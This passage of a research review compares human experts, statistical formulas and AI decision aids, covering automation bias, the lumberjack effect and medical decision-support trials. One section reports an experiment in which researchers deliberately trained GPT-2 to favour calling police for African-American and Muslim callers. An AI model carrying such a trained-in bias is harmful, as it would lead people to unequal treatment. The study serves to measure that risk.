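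A formula can also combine values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet with more stopping power, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then had ballistics experts rate each bullet for stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how important each aim was, so Hammond and Adelman weighted all three equally. The bullet chosen by the formula stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it. The facts and the values came from different people, as advocates of front-end support want, but here a formula also made the choice.

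### Rare facts and the freedom to override

The best-known objection to formulas comes from Meehl himself. An equation might give a 90 per cent probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but nobody would rely on it after learning that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare to be included in the equation, but a person sees at once that he won't go. A doctor may likewise know something decisive about a patient, such as a recent blow to the chest, that the software has no field for.

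Experts have beaten formulas in some medical studies, but in the ones that Dawes and colleagues examined, the experts had more information. One study compared APACHE-II, a score for the severity of illness in intensive care, with a specialist who had taken the patient's history, performed a physical examination and reviewed the laboratory results and X-rays. The specialist predicted better, but it is unclear whether she combined the evidence better or simply had more of it. A later version of the score, APACHE-III, did better than doctors at predicting who would survive to leave hospital, which suggests that improving the formula can overcome at least some of the experts' advantage.

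One compromise is to show the expert the formula's answer and let her override it when she knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. In the few early tests of this arrangement, people did worse than the formula alone. Lewis Goldberg gave clinicians a simple rule, about 70 per cent accurate, for telling neurosis from psychosis in the results of a personality test, but their judgements were less accurate than the rule. In 1986 Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen ran a similar test with baseball questions. They asked people which of several players had won an award for the season's most valuable player, and told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70 per cent of the time. Anyone who always followed this rule would have got 14 answers right. Neither the baseball experts nor the novices averaged that many, and the experts did worse than the novices,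 apparently because they used the rule less often.

These experiments show that people see too many "broken legs", or reasons to override the formula. Consistent with this, when psychologists split an expert's judgements into a part that a linear formula can reproduce, random inconsistency, and a consistent remainder that might reflect intuition, only the first part has tended to correlate with the facts. Dawes also tested his own admissions committee. Its members believed that a formula was screening out weak applicants, but he secretly passed on those below the cut-off who seemed to have some special strength. His colleagues did not notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every such applicant, there was another above the cut-off with a comparable strength.

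Judges in court have more opportunity to use information that a formula lacks than people working from an admissions file or a personality test. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, and they appeared to make more use of relevant information that it lacked. So some experts can recognise real exceptions. To identify them, a hospital would have to record overrides and their results, since confidence alone would not be enough.

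### Putting a person's estimate together with a machine's

Overriding is a crude way to use two opinions because it discards one. Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch, who studied business forecasts, proposed a fixed compromise of "50% model and 50% manager." If the software gave an 18 per cent probability of a heart attack and the doctor gave 30 per cent, the combined estimate would be 24 per cent. Averaging uses what the doctor knows and the software doesn't, and it limits the damage when her instinct is wrong. Because the weights are fixed, the average is still a mechanical prediction, with the doctor's opinion as one of the inputs.

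Most aids leave the user to combine the evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well professional radiologists do it. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimated the probability of various conditions. Sometimes they also saw the probabilities from an AI model trained on CheXpert, a collection of X-rays that Stanford researchers released in 2019. Independently of this, they sometimes saw the patient's clinical history, which the model never had.

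Having the patient's history made the radiologists more accurate, but having the model's estimates did not on average, even though the model alone was more accurate than most of them. The estimates improved the radiologists' accuracy when the model was confident and reduced it when the model was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attributed the lack of average improvement to two errors. The radiologists gave the model's estimates too little weight relative to their own readings, and they treated the two as independent evidence even though both came largely from the same image.

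The second error is easiest to see in odds. Suppose one patient in ten has fluid around the lungs, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely in patients with fluid as in patients without it, and the model gives an output that is six times as likely. If the two were independent, she could multiply them:

(1/9) × 4 × 6 = 24/9

These odds correspond to a probability of 73 per cent. But a harmless shadow that misleads the radiologist may also mislead the model. If the two findings together are only eight times as likely in patients with fluid as in patients without it, the odds are 8/9 and the probability is 47 per cent. A doctor with a treatment threshold of 60 per cent would treat the patient at 73 per cent but not at 47 per cent. To combine the estimates correctly, the radiologist would need to know how often she and the model make the same mistakes,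 which radiologists have little chance to learn at work.

Given these errors, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a hospital would usually do best to assign each case to either the model or a radiologist, and seldom to a radiologist assisted by the model. A later paper, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, reports similar results from an experiment in which people checked factual claims online with the help of an AI's predictions. Participants again gave the AI too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and they put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases on which the AI was confident and give people the rest along with its predictions, though showing them the predictions added almost nothing to the gains from automation. But a missed tumour does far more harm than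 a wrong answer about a factual claim, so a hospital might reasonably require much greater confidence before it took a radiologist out of a case.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analyzed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. For a hospital that will keep a doctor on every case, the comparison with people alone is the relevant one, and it shows the aids were worth having. The other comparison matters if the hospital could let the software make the assessment alone.

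The result also depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people did, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI has made a mistake. On this evidence, if a diagnostic model improves but doctors keep using it the same way, their involvement could make diagnoses worse than the model's alone, at least on tasks that meet Recht's conditions.

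Most of these experiments predate current large language models, which can explain an assessment and answer questions about it. That may help users spot errors, though in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding an explanation to the AI's output made no significant difference. Their analysis also separates deciding tasks from creating tasks. The losses came from the deciding tasks, a category that covers both an AI that classifies an X-ray and one that recommends what to do.

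## Laboratory experiments comparing information aids with recommendation aids

Pooled results for "deciding tasks" cannot show whether people cope better with a wrong assessment or a wrong recommendation. That requires an experiment that gives each kind of aid to a different group doing the same task and makes both aids err, and few experiments have done this. In three of the best-known ones, wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong assessments. A fourth found no such difference, and its records of what participants looked at help explain why people follow a wrong aid of either kind.

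### Aircraft, ice and artillery

William Crocoll and Bruce Coury ran one of the first such comparisons in 1990. Students identified aircraft in a simulated air-defence task. One group had an aid that reported each aircraft's status, a second had an aid that recommended what to do, a third had both, and a fourth had no aid. When the aids were right, the three aided groups did about equally well, and better than the unaided group. Errors in the aids reduced accuracy less among students who had only the status information than among those who received recommendations.

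Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, studied the question with professional pilots and a more dangerous problem, in-flight icing. Ice can form on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back. A pilot whose iced wing is about to stall should lower the nose and add power. If the ice is on the tailplane, much of that response makes things worse, and the pilot should pull back on the controls instead. Pilots can have trouble telling which condition they face.

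The experiment used a simulated version of a "smart icing system", which engineers were then developing. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, explain that existing sensors mostly detected the ice itself, but the danger comes from its effect on how the aircraft flies. Their system would estimate that effect from the aircraft's own behaviour. They recognised that it could give wrong results, because in their simulations long atmospheric waves could slow an aircraft much as ice does. The experiment's test of how pilots respond to such errors therefore addressed a realistic risk.

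Sarter and Schroeder divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine, and each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches involving ice. One group had no aid. The second had a status display, which showed where the ice was, and the pilots decided how to respond. The third had a command display, which also recommended a response. Accurate information from either display improved the pilots' handling of the ice. Inaccurate information made them do worse than the pilots with no aid, especially with the command display or when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Pilots who made mistakes had mostly followed the display even though the aircraft's movement, which they could feel, contradicted it.

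In this experiment, the diagnosis almost dictates the response. A pilot who believes a status display reading "tailplane" has one procedure to follow, as does a pilot with the command display. Both displays left equally little room for hidden value judgments, so these cannot explain the difference between the groups. A better explanation is that pilots with the status display still had to recall the procedure themselves, which gave them a reason to compare the display with what they felt. That would support the claim that people who choose the action keep a better grasp of the situation. With nine pilots in each group, though, the size of the difference is uncertain.

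In 2007 Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman compared an information aid with three decision aids, and set their reliability at either 80 or 60 per cent. Eighteen students played an artillery controller who had to identify the most dangerous enemy target and match it with a friendly unit under time pressure. The information aid listed the relevant distances. The first decision aid ranked every possible pairing of unit and target, the second gave the best three, and the third gave only the best one.

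Correct output from the aids made the students faster. When aids that were 80 per cent reliable made errors, the students' accuracy fell more with the decision aids than with the information aid, and it fell most with the aid that gave a single answer. At 60 per cent reliability, however, errors by the information aid also reduced accuracy. The advantage of the information aid therefore depended on how often the aids failed, a rate that hospitals cannot set as experimenters do.

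### Fault finding with three aids

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, looked more closely at how people check an aid. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system normally kept oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within limits by itself, but a valve could leak or stick, or a sensor could fail. The student then had to identify which of nine faults had occurred, order the right repair, and keep the affected part of the system steady by hand during the minute the repair took. Two small side tasks added to the workload.

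Fourteen students worked without help throughout. The other 42 were split into three equal groups, each with a different aid for the middle part of the session. The first aid displayed a diagnosis. The second displayed the same diagnosis and listed the actions to take. The third displayed both and, once the student approved, carried out the actions. In the four-stage model, the first aid reached information analysis, the second reached decision selection, and the third reached action implementation. All the students could check a diagnosis by opening the relevant tank levels, flow rates and graphs, and the researchers recorded which readings each student opened and for how long.

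The aids diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly. All three then gave the same wrong diagnosis of the nineteenth, at the end of the third aided block. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and had told them to check it.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and recommended actions | Diagnosis, recommendation and automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to identify a fault | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
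| Average time oxygen was out of range | 142.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 103.1 seconds |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

When the aids worked correctly, students who used them diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with about 91 per cent for students without an aid. Adding recommended actions to the diagnosis brought almost no further gain and did no clear harm. When the aids gave a wrong diagnosis, the proportion of students who followed it did not differ significantly between the aids, but only one of the 14 unaided students got that fault wrong.

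The finding of no difference is weak evidence because the groups were so small. If 5 of 14 students in one group followed a wrong diagnosis, at least 12 of 14 in another would have to do so for Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, to give a significant result at the usual 5 per cent level. The experiment could have missed anything short of a very large effect. In every group the error was a wrong diagnosis, so the experiment tested whether a list of actions makes people less likely to notice a bad diagnosis. It did not test an aid that diagnoses correctly and then recommends the wrong action.

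Even so, the result counts against the argument that choosing the action keeps a person alert. Students with the first decision aid had to plan every response themselves, yet 43 per cent of them acted on a diagnosis that the readings clearly contradicted.

Seven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped some of the necessary readings, but the other 11 had opened all of them. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students kept opening the readings as their training required but no longer paid attention to what the readings showed. So if a hospital displays the heart tracing beside the software's diagnosis and records that the doctor opened it, this does not establish that she checked the diagnosis against the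 tracing.

In a second experiment, 88 students used only the most automated aid. The researchers stopped the simulation just after the wrong diagnosis and asked the students what they had seen. The answers suggested that students made the same error for different reasons. Some had not fully checked the diagnosis. Some had opened the right readings but could not report what those readings showed. Others could report the contradiction but had sided with the aid anyway. Experiencing a failure changed the students' behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did.

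In the first experiment, the third aid had drawbacks that the other two did not. Students who used it accepted its diagnoses sooner, although all groups received the same diagnoses. Students could confirm the hardest faults only by changing a setting and watching the effect, and those with the third aid skipped this step more often. After the researchers removed the aids, the first two groups kept the oxygen in range better than at the start of the session because they had practiced, while the third group did slightly worse. The third group could still diagnose faults, but they were out of practice at steadying the system because the aid had been doing it for them.

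### A biased model that flagged or recommended

A recommendation can also reflect a prejudice that its user does not share. In 2022, Hammaad Adam and colleagues tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training. Participants read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line about men in a mental-health emergency and decided whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers randomly varied each man's race and religion, so any consistent difference in how often participants sent the police must have come from those details.

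Some participants had advice from a version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Adam and colleagues had deliberately trained it to favour calling the police when the man was African-American or Muslim. Some of these participants received prescriptive advice, which named the service to call. Others received the same biased judgement as a descriptive flag, which marked the call as carrying a risk of violence and left the decision to them.

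Without advice, clinicians and laypeople treated the groups of men alike. Biased recommendations led both clinicians and laypeople to send the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, but with biased flags they decided much as they had without advice. The model's age matters little to this result, because the researchers deliberately trained it to be biased, as someone could train a newer model, and participants responded only to the words on the screen.

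The experiment is unusually relevant to the choice between front-end and back-end support because it was far larger than the others, included professionals, and replaced the recommendation with a flag instead of showing both. However, its measure favours flags. Adam and colleagues measured whether decisions were biased, and a participant who ignores every flag would count as unbiased. People who disregard a flag when it is wrong may also disregard it when it correctly warns them that a caller is armed. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots did benefit from accurate status information, so people do not always ignore a plain assessment.

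### Pooling eighteen experiments

Single experiments of this size disagree partly by chance, so in 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. They wanted to test the lumberjack effect, which Wickens had named after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. It predicts that as the degree of automation rises, people perform better while the automation works and worse when it fails.

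Few of the studies reported how large their effects were, so the team used rankings. Within each study, they ranked the aids by degree of automation, with working by hand lowest. They had no way to rank an aid with high authority at an early stage against one with low authority at a late stage, but none of the 18 studies made that comparison. They then ranked the aids by their results, treating two aids as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

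To compare the two rankings they used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1. It takes every pair of conditions in a study and counts how often the more automated one also had the higher result. If no two conditions have the same degree of automation, the formula is

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(all pairs × pairs not tied on the result)

The fault-finding experiment shows how this works. Its four conditions, from no aid to automatic action, make six pairs. On the speed of identifying faults, students without an aid were slowest, the first two aids tied, and the third was fastest. Five pairs therefore agree and one is tied:

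τ = (5 − 0) / √(6 × 5) = 0.91

The team averaged such figures across the studies for each kind of result.

| Result | Studies | Average τ | Pattern across studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the aid works | 16 | +0.51 | 12 rose with automation, 3 showed no relation, 1 fell |
| Performance by hand after the aid breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 5 fell, 3 showed no clear relation, 1 rose |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 | 5 fell, 4 showed no relation, 2 rose |
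| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 | 6 fell, 4 showed no relation, 2 rose |

The result in the first row is fairly convincing. The others are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but they are weak averages over studies that disagree, and the fall in workload narrowly missed statistical significance. The method also counts a large loss the same as a slight one if both are significant, and it counts a real loss as a tie if the study was too small to detect it. One of the clearest trade-offs came from an experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues on controlling a simulated robotic arm, in which more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but also reduced awareness.

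Onnasch and colleagues concluded from the overall pattern that, in practice, no degree of automation is without drawbacks. Earlier researchers had recommended a medium level to combine the advantages of low and high automation. In these data, each increase in automation seemed to improve routine performance but cause more trouble after a failure.

### The boundary between analysis and choice

The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues became influential for its claim that a critical boundary lies between analysing information and selecting an action, beyond which automation harms performance after a breakdown much more. The team picked out six studies that compared an aid that only acquired or analysed information with one that also selected an action. Four of the six were the experiments by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, Rovira and colleagues, and Manzey and colleagues. Across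 the six studies, the average correlation between automation and routine performance rose from 0.51 to 0.68, while the correlation with performance after a breakdown went from −0.34 to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues' explanation was that people understand a situation better when they choose the action themselves, much as they remember words better when they have produced them than when they have only read them. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a failure would be serious.

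The figure of −0.90 is only weak support for automating diagnosis and leaving the choice to people, because only two of the six studies measured how people performed by hand after an aid broke down. Both were by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, the fault-finding experiment of 2012 and an experiment of 2011. Their correlations were −0.82 and −1.

The first of these can be worked out from the results above. Three aids make three pairs. After the aids had gone, students who had used the first two performed alike, and students who had used the third performed worse. One pair is therefore tied and two disagree:

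τ = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) = −0.82

This correlation comes entirely from the third aid, which carried out the actions. Moving from a diagnosis to a recommendation made no difference. So in one of the two studies behind the claimed boundary, performance dropped a stage later, between recommending an action and performing it. That is also where one would expect people to lose a manual skill, since they stop using it. The other study's score of −1 means that performance fell with every increase in automation it compared, but a rank correlation does not measure the size of those drops.

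Better evidence for the boundary comes from studies of wrong advice, which the −0.90 leaves out because the meta-analysis measured performance after a breakdown only for aids that had stopped working altogether. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, distinguishes missing advice, which catches people who have stopped monitoring, from incorrect advice, which misleads people who follow it. Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues all studied wrong advice and found that it did more harm when it told people what to do. Wrong advice is also the more relevant failure for doctors, whose software is far more likely to misjudge a patient than to stop working. Three small experiments therefore support a boundary, while a fourth, by Manzey and colleagues, found no difference but could easily have missed one.

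### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

Onnasch and colleagues acknowledged that they had few studies to work with, and students had taken part in 14 of the 18. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2018) raised a more fundamental objection, that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones. If they are right, the behaviour of a complex system emerges from the interaction of its parts, and no number of experiments on simple tasks will predict how people perform in it. They traced their doubts to a series of studies that began in 1997, mostly in the control-room simulator of the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme in Norway.

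Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The effect predicts that crews with more automation will know less about the state of the plant and cope worse with a fault. The crews worked through realistic procedures by hand and with a computerised procedure system set to three degrees of automation. During the exercise, a valve that should have closed stayed open. The crews' measured awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and fault handling did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

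Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who defend the effect, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). They objected first that the fault was in a plant valve, while the procedure system that helped the crews kept working throughout. There is no reason to expect a more capable assistant to make a crew worse at handling a fault if the assistant itself works correctly. A proper test would have had the procedure system stop or suggest a wrong step.

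They also pointed out that the study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance when the automation fails. The awareness measure asked operators how important various plant readings were, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Eight crews in each condition might have been too few to detect a real effect. And operators' answers about whether they felt out of the loop did fit the lumberjack effect, though Jamieson and Skraaning had given those answers little weight.

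The objection about the valve is the strongest. It means that the nuclear study does not contradict Sarter and Schroeder or Rovira and colleagues, whose aids gave wrong output. But the study is still relevant to anyone who installs such a system, because much of the worry about automation is that people will respond slowly to unusual events, whether or not the machine caused them. A doctor, for example, may have to notice that a patient is deteriorating for reasons unrelated to the software's advice. In this simulator, trained crews with more automation were no worse at responding to such events, as far as a study of eight crews can show.

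The objection about sample size applies to both sides. Nine pilots per group, 14 students per group and eight crews per condition are too few to show that an effect is absent. When studies this small do find an effect, their estimate of its size is also unreliable, because they reach significance only when the result happens to be large.

Wickens and colleagues agreed that the question remained open for complex work and called for more studies with real operators. One such study, *Impact of Automation* by Balfe et al., already partly supported the sceptics. It compared three levels of automation in a simulation of railway signalling. Workload fell as automation increased, in normal running and during disruptions, and performance varied least between people at the highest level. The middle level brought much of the benefit and might cost less to build. Here too, however, the disruptions were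 to the trains and were not wrong decisions by the automation. Skraaning and Jamieson reopened the debate in 2024 by examining airline accidents in which the automation failed in much more complicated ways than switching off or naming the wrong fault, and the dispute has continued since.

### How often the aid fails

Using novices in experiments may matter less than critics suppose. Onnasch and colleagues found no difference between professionals and students, although they were unlikely to detect one with only three studies of professionals. More persuasively, the pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment showed the same pattern as the students in Crocoll and Coury's, and Adam's clinicians followed biased recommendations, as his laypeople did. However, none of these participants had used the aid for months on real cases or had to answer for the outcome.

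The rate of failure is a more serious difficulty, because it can determine which aid gives higher overall accuracy. Suppose that people choose the right action 90 per cent of the time when given a correct diagnosis and 95 per cent of the time when given a correct recommendation. When the aid is wrong, the first group chooses correctly 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. These figures are invented, but they follow the same pattern as the results for pilots and artillery controllers, in which a recommendation helped a little more than a diagnosis when it was right and hurt a good deal more when it was wrong.

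| | Aid right 60 per cent of the time | Aid right 80 per cent of the time | Aid right 95 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 78 per cent | 84 per cent | 88.5 per cent |
| Recommendation | 73 per cent | 84 per cent | 92.3 per cent |

Whether an experiment favours information aids or recommendation aids depends on how reliable the experimenter makes them. At 60 per cent reliability, the experimenter will conclude that designers should stop at the diagnosis, and at 95 per cent, that the aid should also recommend a choice. Experimenters have good reason to set reliability low, since they need enough failures to analyse from a short session, but the aids that hospitals and airlines are willing to buy probably fail less often. These experiments also mostly compare only the cases in which the aid was wrong, which shows which errors are harder to resist but not which aid people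 should have.

The figures for wrong output also may not hold for a more reliable aid, because people adjust to how often an aid fails. Manzey's students had seen 18 correct diagnoses when the first wrong one appeared. A doctor might see several hundred, and catch fewer errors for that reason. In the invented example, the recommendation aid would still do better than the diagnostic aid. At 95 per cent reliability, the recommendation would lead to the right action in just over 90 per cent of cases even if people never caught an error.

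The ranking could reverse if the harm from each error is taken into account. Most of the extra cases that pilots get right with a recommendation may be ones they would otherwise have handled a little clumsily, while a pilot who obeys a wrong command close to the ground may lose the aircraft. If one such error does as much harm as twenty clumsy responses, a designer should not compare the aids by the average accuracy in the table, and needs to know which mistakes each kind of aid produces as well as how many.

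## Reviews of medical trials: success rates by function of the aid

Laboratory experiments can directly compare aids that diagnose with aids that recommend a choice, but their participants don't treat real patients. In medical trials, doctors treat real patients, some with an aid and some without, and researchers compare what the doctors did and how their patients fared. These trials usually test one aid against none, so reviewers compare kinds of aid indirectly, by sorting the trials by the aid's purpose and counting the successes. In the best-known count, aids for diagnosis did worst. This ranking is weak evidence on whether to support diagnosis or choice, because researchers judged the different kinds of aid by very different standards.

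### One hundred trials in four classes

*Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance* (Garg, Adhikari and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 100 controlled trials from 1973 to 2004, 88 of them randomized, with more than 92,000 patients. Each trial compared care with a clinical decision support system to routine care without one, and in each a health professional reviewed the software's advice about a particular patient before anyone acted on it. The review excluded systems that only summarised a patient's data, systems that only medical students used, and systems for analysing images. It also excluded studies that checked the accuracy of a program's diagnoses but never compared its use in a clinic with routine care. The review therefore leaves out much of the evidence on how accurately software diagnoses.

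The reviewers separated practitioner performance (what the health professional did) from patient outcomes such as symptoms, complications and death. They counted a trial as a success if at least half of the outcomes measured showed a statistically significant improvement. By this rule, practitioner performance improved in 62 of the 97 trials that measured it (64 per cent).

| Class of aid | Trials with improved performance | Share | 95 per cent interval | Trials with improved patient outcomes |
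|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 4 of 10 | 40 per cent | 17 to 69 per cent | 0 of 5 |
| Reminders for preventive care | 16 of 21 | 76 per cent | 55 to 89 per cent | 0 of 1 |
| Disease management | 23 of 37 | 62 per cent | 46 to 76 per cent | 5 of 27 |
| Drug dosing and prescribing | 19 of 29 | 66 per cent | 47 to 80 per cent | 2 of 19 |

The intervals are not in the review. They come from Wilson's formula, which suits small samples. If *p* is the share of successes among *n* trials and *z* is 1.96, the limits are

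[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For diagnosis, *p* is 0.4 and *n* is 10, so the limits are (0.592 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or 17 and 69 per cent. Ten trials are therefore too few to distinguish a success rate of one in six from a rate of two in three. The other three classes together succeeded in 58 of 87 trials, or 67 per cent. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of 0.16 for a difference at least this large if the true rates were equal. Garg and colleagues had predicted that reminders would do better than the other classes, but they found no significant association.

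Patient outcomes improved in only 7 of the 52 trials that measured them, and no trial showed a reduction in deaths. This is weak evidence that the aids don't benefit patients, because most of the trials were too small to detect a benefit. Researchers in only nine trials reported choosing the sample size to detect a change in a patient outcome.

The rules in this older software usually came from expert opinion or practice guidelines, so the 40 per cent success rate is not a test of the statistical formulas that outperformed experts in research in Meehl's tradition. Two of the four diagnostic successes, though, came from predictive instruments for patients with a possible heart attack.

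### What a count of successes leaves out

Counting successes, often called vote counting, gives a trial with 20 patients the same weight as one with 10,000 and ignores the size of an improvement. In two of the trials that Garg and colleagues reviewed, dosing software shortened hospital stays, from 8.7 to 6.3 days for patients on theophylline (an asthma drug) and from 20.3 to 16.0 days for patients on a class of antibiotics. Both trials count as failures on patient outcomes because most of the other outcomes measured did not improve.

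A trial's score can depend on which outcomes the reviewer lists. One trial tested a program for diagnosing a blocked bowel, which cut the time to diagnosis from 16 hours to 1. Garg and colleagues listed two performance outcomes, time to diagnosis and correct diagnosis, and scored the trial as a success. A later review from the same group at McMaster University in Canada, *Computerized clinical decision support systems for acute care management* (Sahota, Lloyd and colleagues, 2011), listed three outcomes and scored the trial as having no effect. If only speed improved, that would be half of the outcomes in the first review but a third of those in the second. With the later score, the diagnostic class falls to 3 successes in 10.

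Counting successful trials also puts aids that can produce only small gains at a disadvantage, and diagnostic aids may be among them. Suppose doctors correctly diagnose 84 per cent of patients without help. A program correctly diagnoses half of the remaining patients, doctors accept half of those diagnoses, and the program never misleads them. Accuracy rises by 4 percentage points, to 88 per cent. Now suppose doctors give a recommended vaccine to 50 per cent of eligible patients, and a reminder prompts them to vaccinate a fifth of the rest. The rate rises by 10 percentage points, to 60 per cent, although doctors ignored the reminder far more often than they rejected the program's correct diagnoses.

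The median trial in Garg and colleagues' review had 488 patients. With 244 patients in each group, a trial of this reminder would have about a 61 per cent chance of a significant result, and a trial of the diagnostic program about 25 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance, the reminder trial would need about 380 patients per group and the diagnostic trial nearly 1,200. A reviewer who counted successes would therefore rank the reminder well ahead, even though both aids work every time. The example is invented, but the problem is general because there is more room to improve a task that doctors often forget than a judgement they usually get right.

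### Getting a task done and getting an answer right

Trials also measure improvement differently for each class of aid. Reminders prompt doctors to do something everyone already agrees is right, such as offering a mammogram to a woman of a certain age, so researchers count how often doctors do it. Only about three of the ten trials of diagnostic aids measured the diagnosis itself. Most of the others measured what followed from it, including admissions, referrals, prescriptions and waiting times.

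Patient outcomes depend on the choice of treatment and on the hospital, so a program could improve diagnosis and still fail the trial. *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (Wyatt, 1999) gives an example from one of the ten trials, Wyatt's own trial of a program that advised on chest pain. The delays and mistakes in managing these patients came largely from a shortage of beds in the cardiac unit, which better advice could not fix.

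Some of the labels are doubtful too. One of the four diagnostic successes was a system in a mental health clinic that increased screening for mood disorders by 25 per cent, and its researchers described it as a computer reminder. Counting it as a reminder leaves diagnosis with 3 successes in 9 trials and gives reminders 17 in 22. Garg and colleagues classed diabetes software as disease management, but most trials of it measured whether doctors examined patients' eyes and feet or checked their cholesterol, which are ways of collecting cues. The four classes group software by its medical use and do not separate aids for the front end of a decision from aids for the back end.

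Automation bias could also inflate the success rates of aids that recommend an action. Four of the five trials of systems that covered prescribing for many drugs measured performance by how far doctors followed the software's advice, so a doctor who accepted a bad recommendation counted towards success. Garg and colleagues did not assess whether the systems' recommendations were sound, but they thought unsound recommendations were unlikely to explain the lack of benefit to patients.

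### Prompting, developers and demand

Some systems display their advice automatically, while others require the doctor to open them. Garg and colleagues found that performance improved in 44 of 60 trials of automatic systems (73 per cent) and 17 of 36 trials of the others (47 per cent). After they adjusted for trial quality, the odds of success were three times as high with automatic prompting (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 7.1). This might explain why diagnostic aids did poorly, since reminders normally appear automatically, while a doctor may have to open a diagnostic program and type in the symptoms. If every reminder was automatic and no diagnostic aid was, the success rates expected from prompting alone would be 73 per cent for reminders and 47 per cent for diagnostic aids, compared with actual rates of 76 and 40 per cent.

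The prediction is partly circular, because the reminders helped to produce the 73 per cent. On the same assumption, if we exclude both the reminders and the diagnostic aids, automatic systems succeeded in 28 of 39 trials (72 per cent) and the others in 13 of 26 (50 per cent). Automatic prompting would therefore still be associated with success among aids for managing disease and choosing drugs. Garg and colleagues did not report how many of the ten diagnostic aids doctors had to open themselves, so we cannot tell how much of the gap automatic prompting explains.

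Success rates varied even more with who ran the trial. Performance improved in 51 of 69 trials whose authors had developed the software (74 per cent) but in only 5 of 18 run by outsiders (28 per cent). Developers may train users better and fit the software to their own hospital. They may also judge its results too favourably or leave failures unpublished. At these rates, the developer effect could explain the diagnostic aids' 40 per cent success rate only if outsiders had run about seven of the ten diagnostic trials. Sahota and colleagues' data show that two of the ten had developers as authors, so outsiders would have needed to run seven of the other eight, which is unlikely because they ran only about a fifth of all trials. The developer effect casts more doubt on the 64 per cent success rate for all the aids together than on the gap between classes.

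Wyatt proposed a different explanation, that doctors seldom want help with diagnosis. He argued that many patients have already been diagnosed with a chronic disease, and that specific tests often establish the diagnosis in the rest. He cited a 1990 study by Brian Haynes and colleagues, who gave doctors online access to MEDLINE, a database of medical research, for use in managing patients. Only 6 per cent of the doctors' queries concerned diagnosis, and 41 per cent concerned the choice of therapy. Wyatt therefore expected diagnostic aids to be less effective, and found support in a 1998 review in which 1 of 5 diagnostic trials showed an improvement, against 33 of 45 trials of advice on therapy or prevention. Garg and colleagues' review updates the 1998 review and shares many of its trials, so the two counts are not independent evidence.

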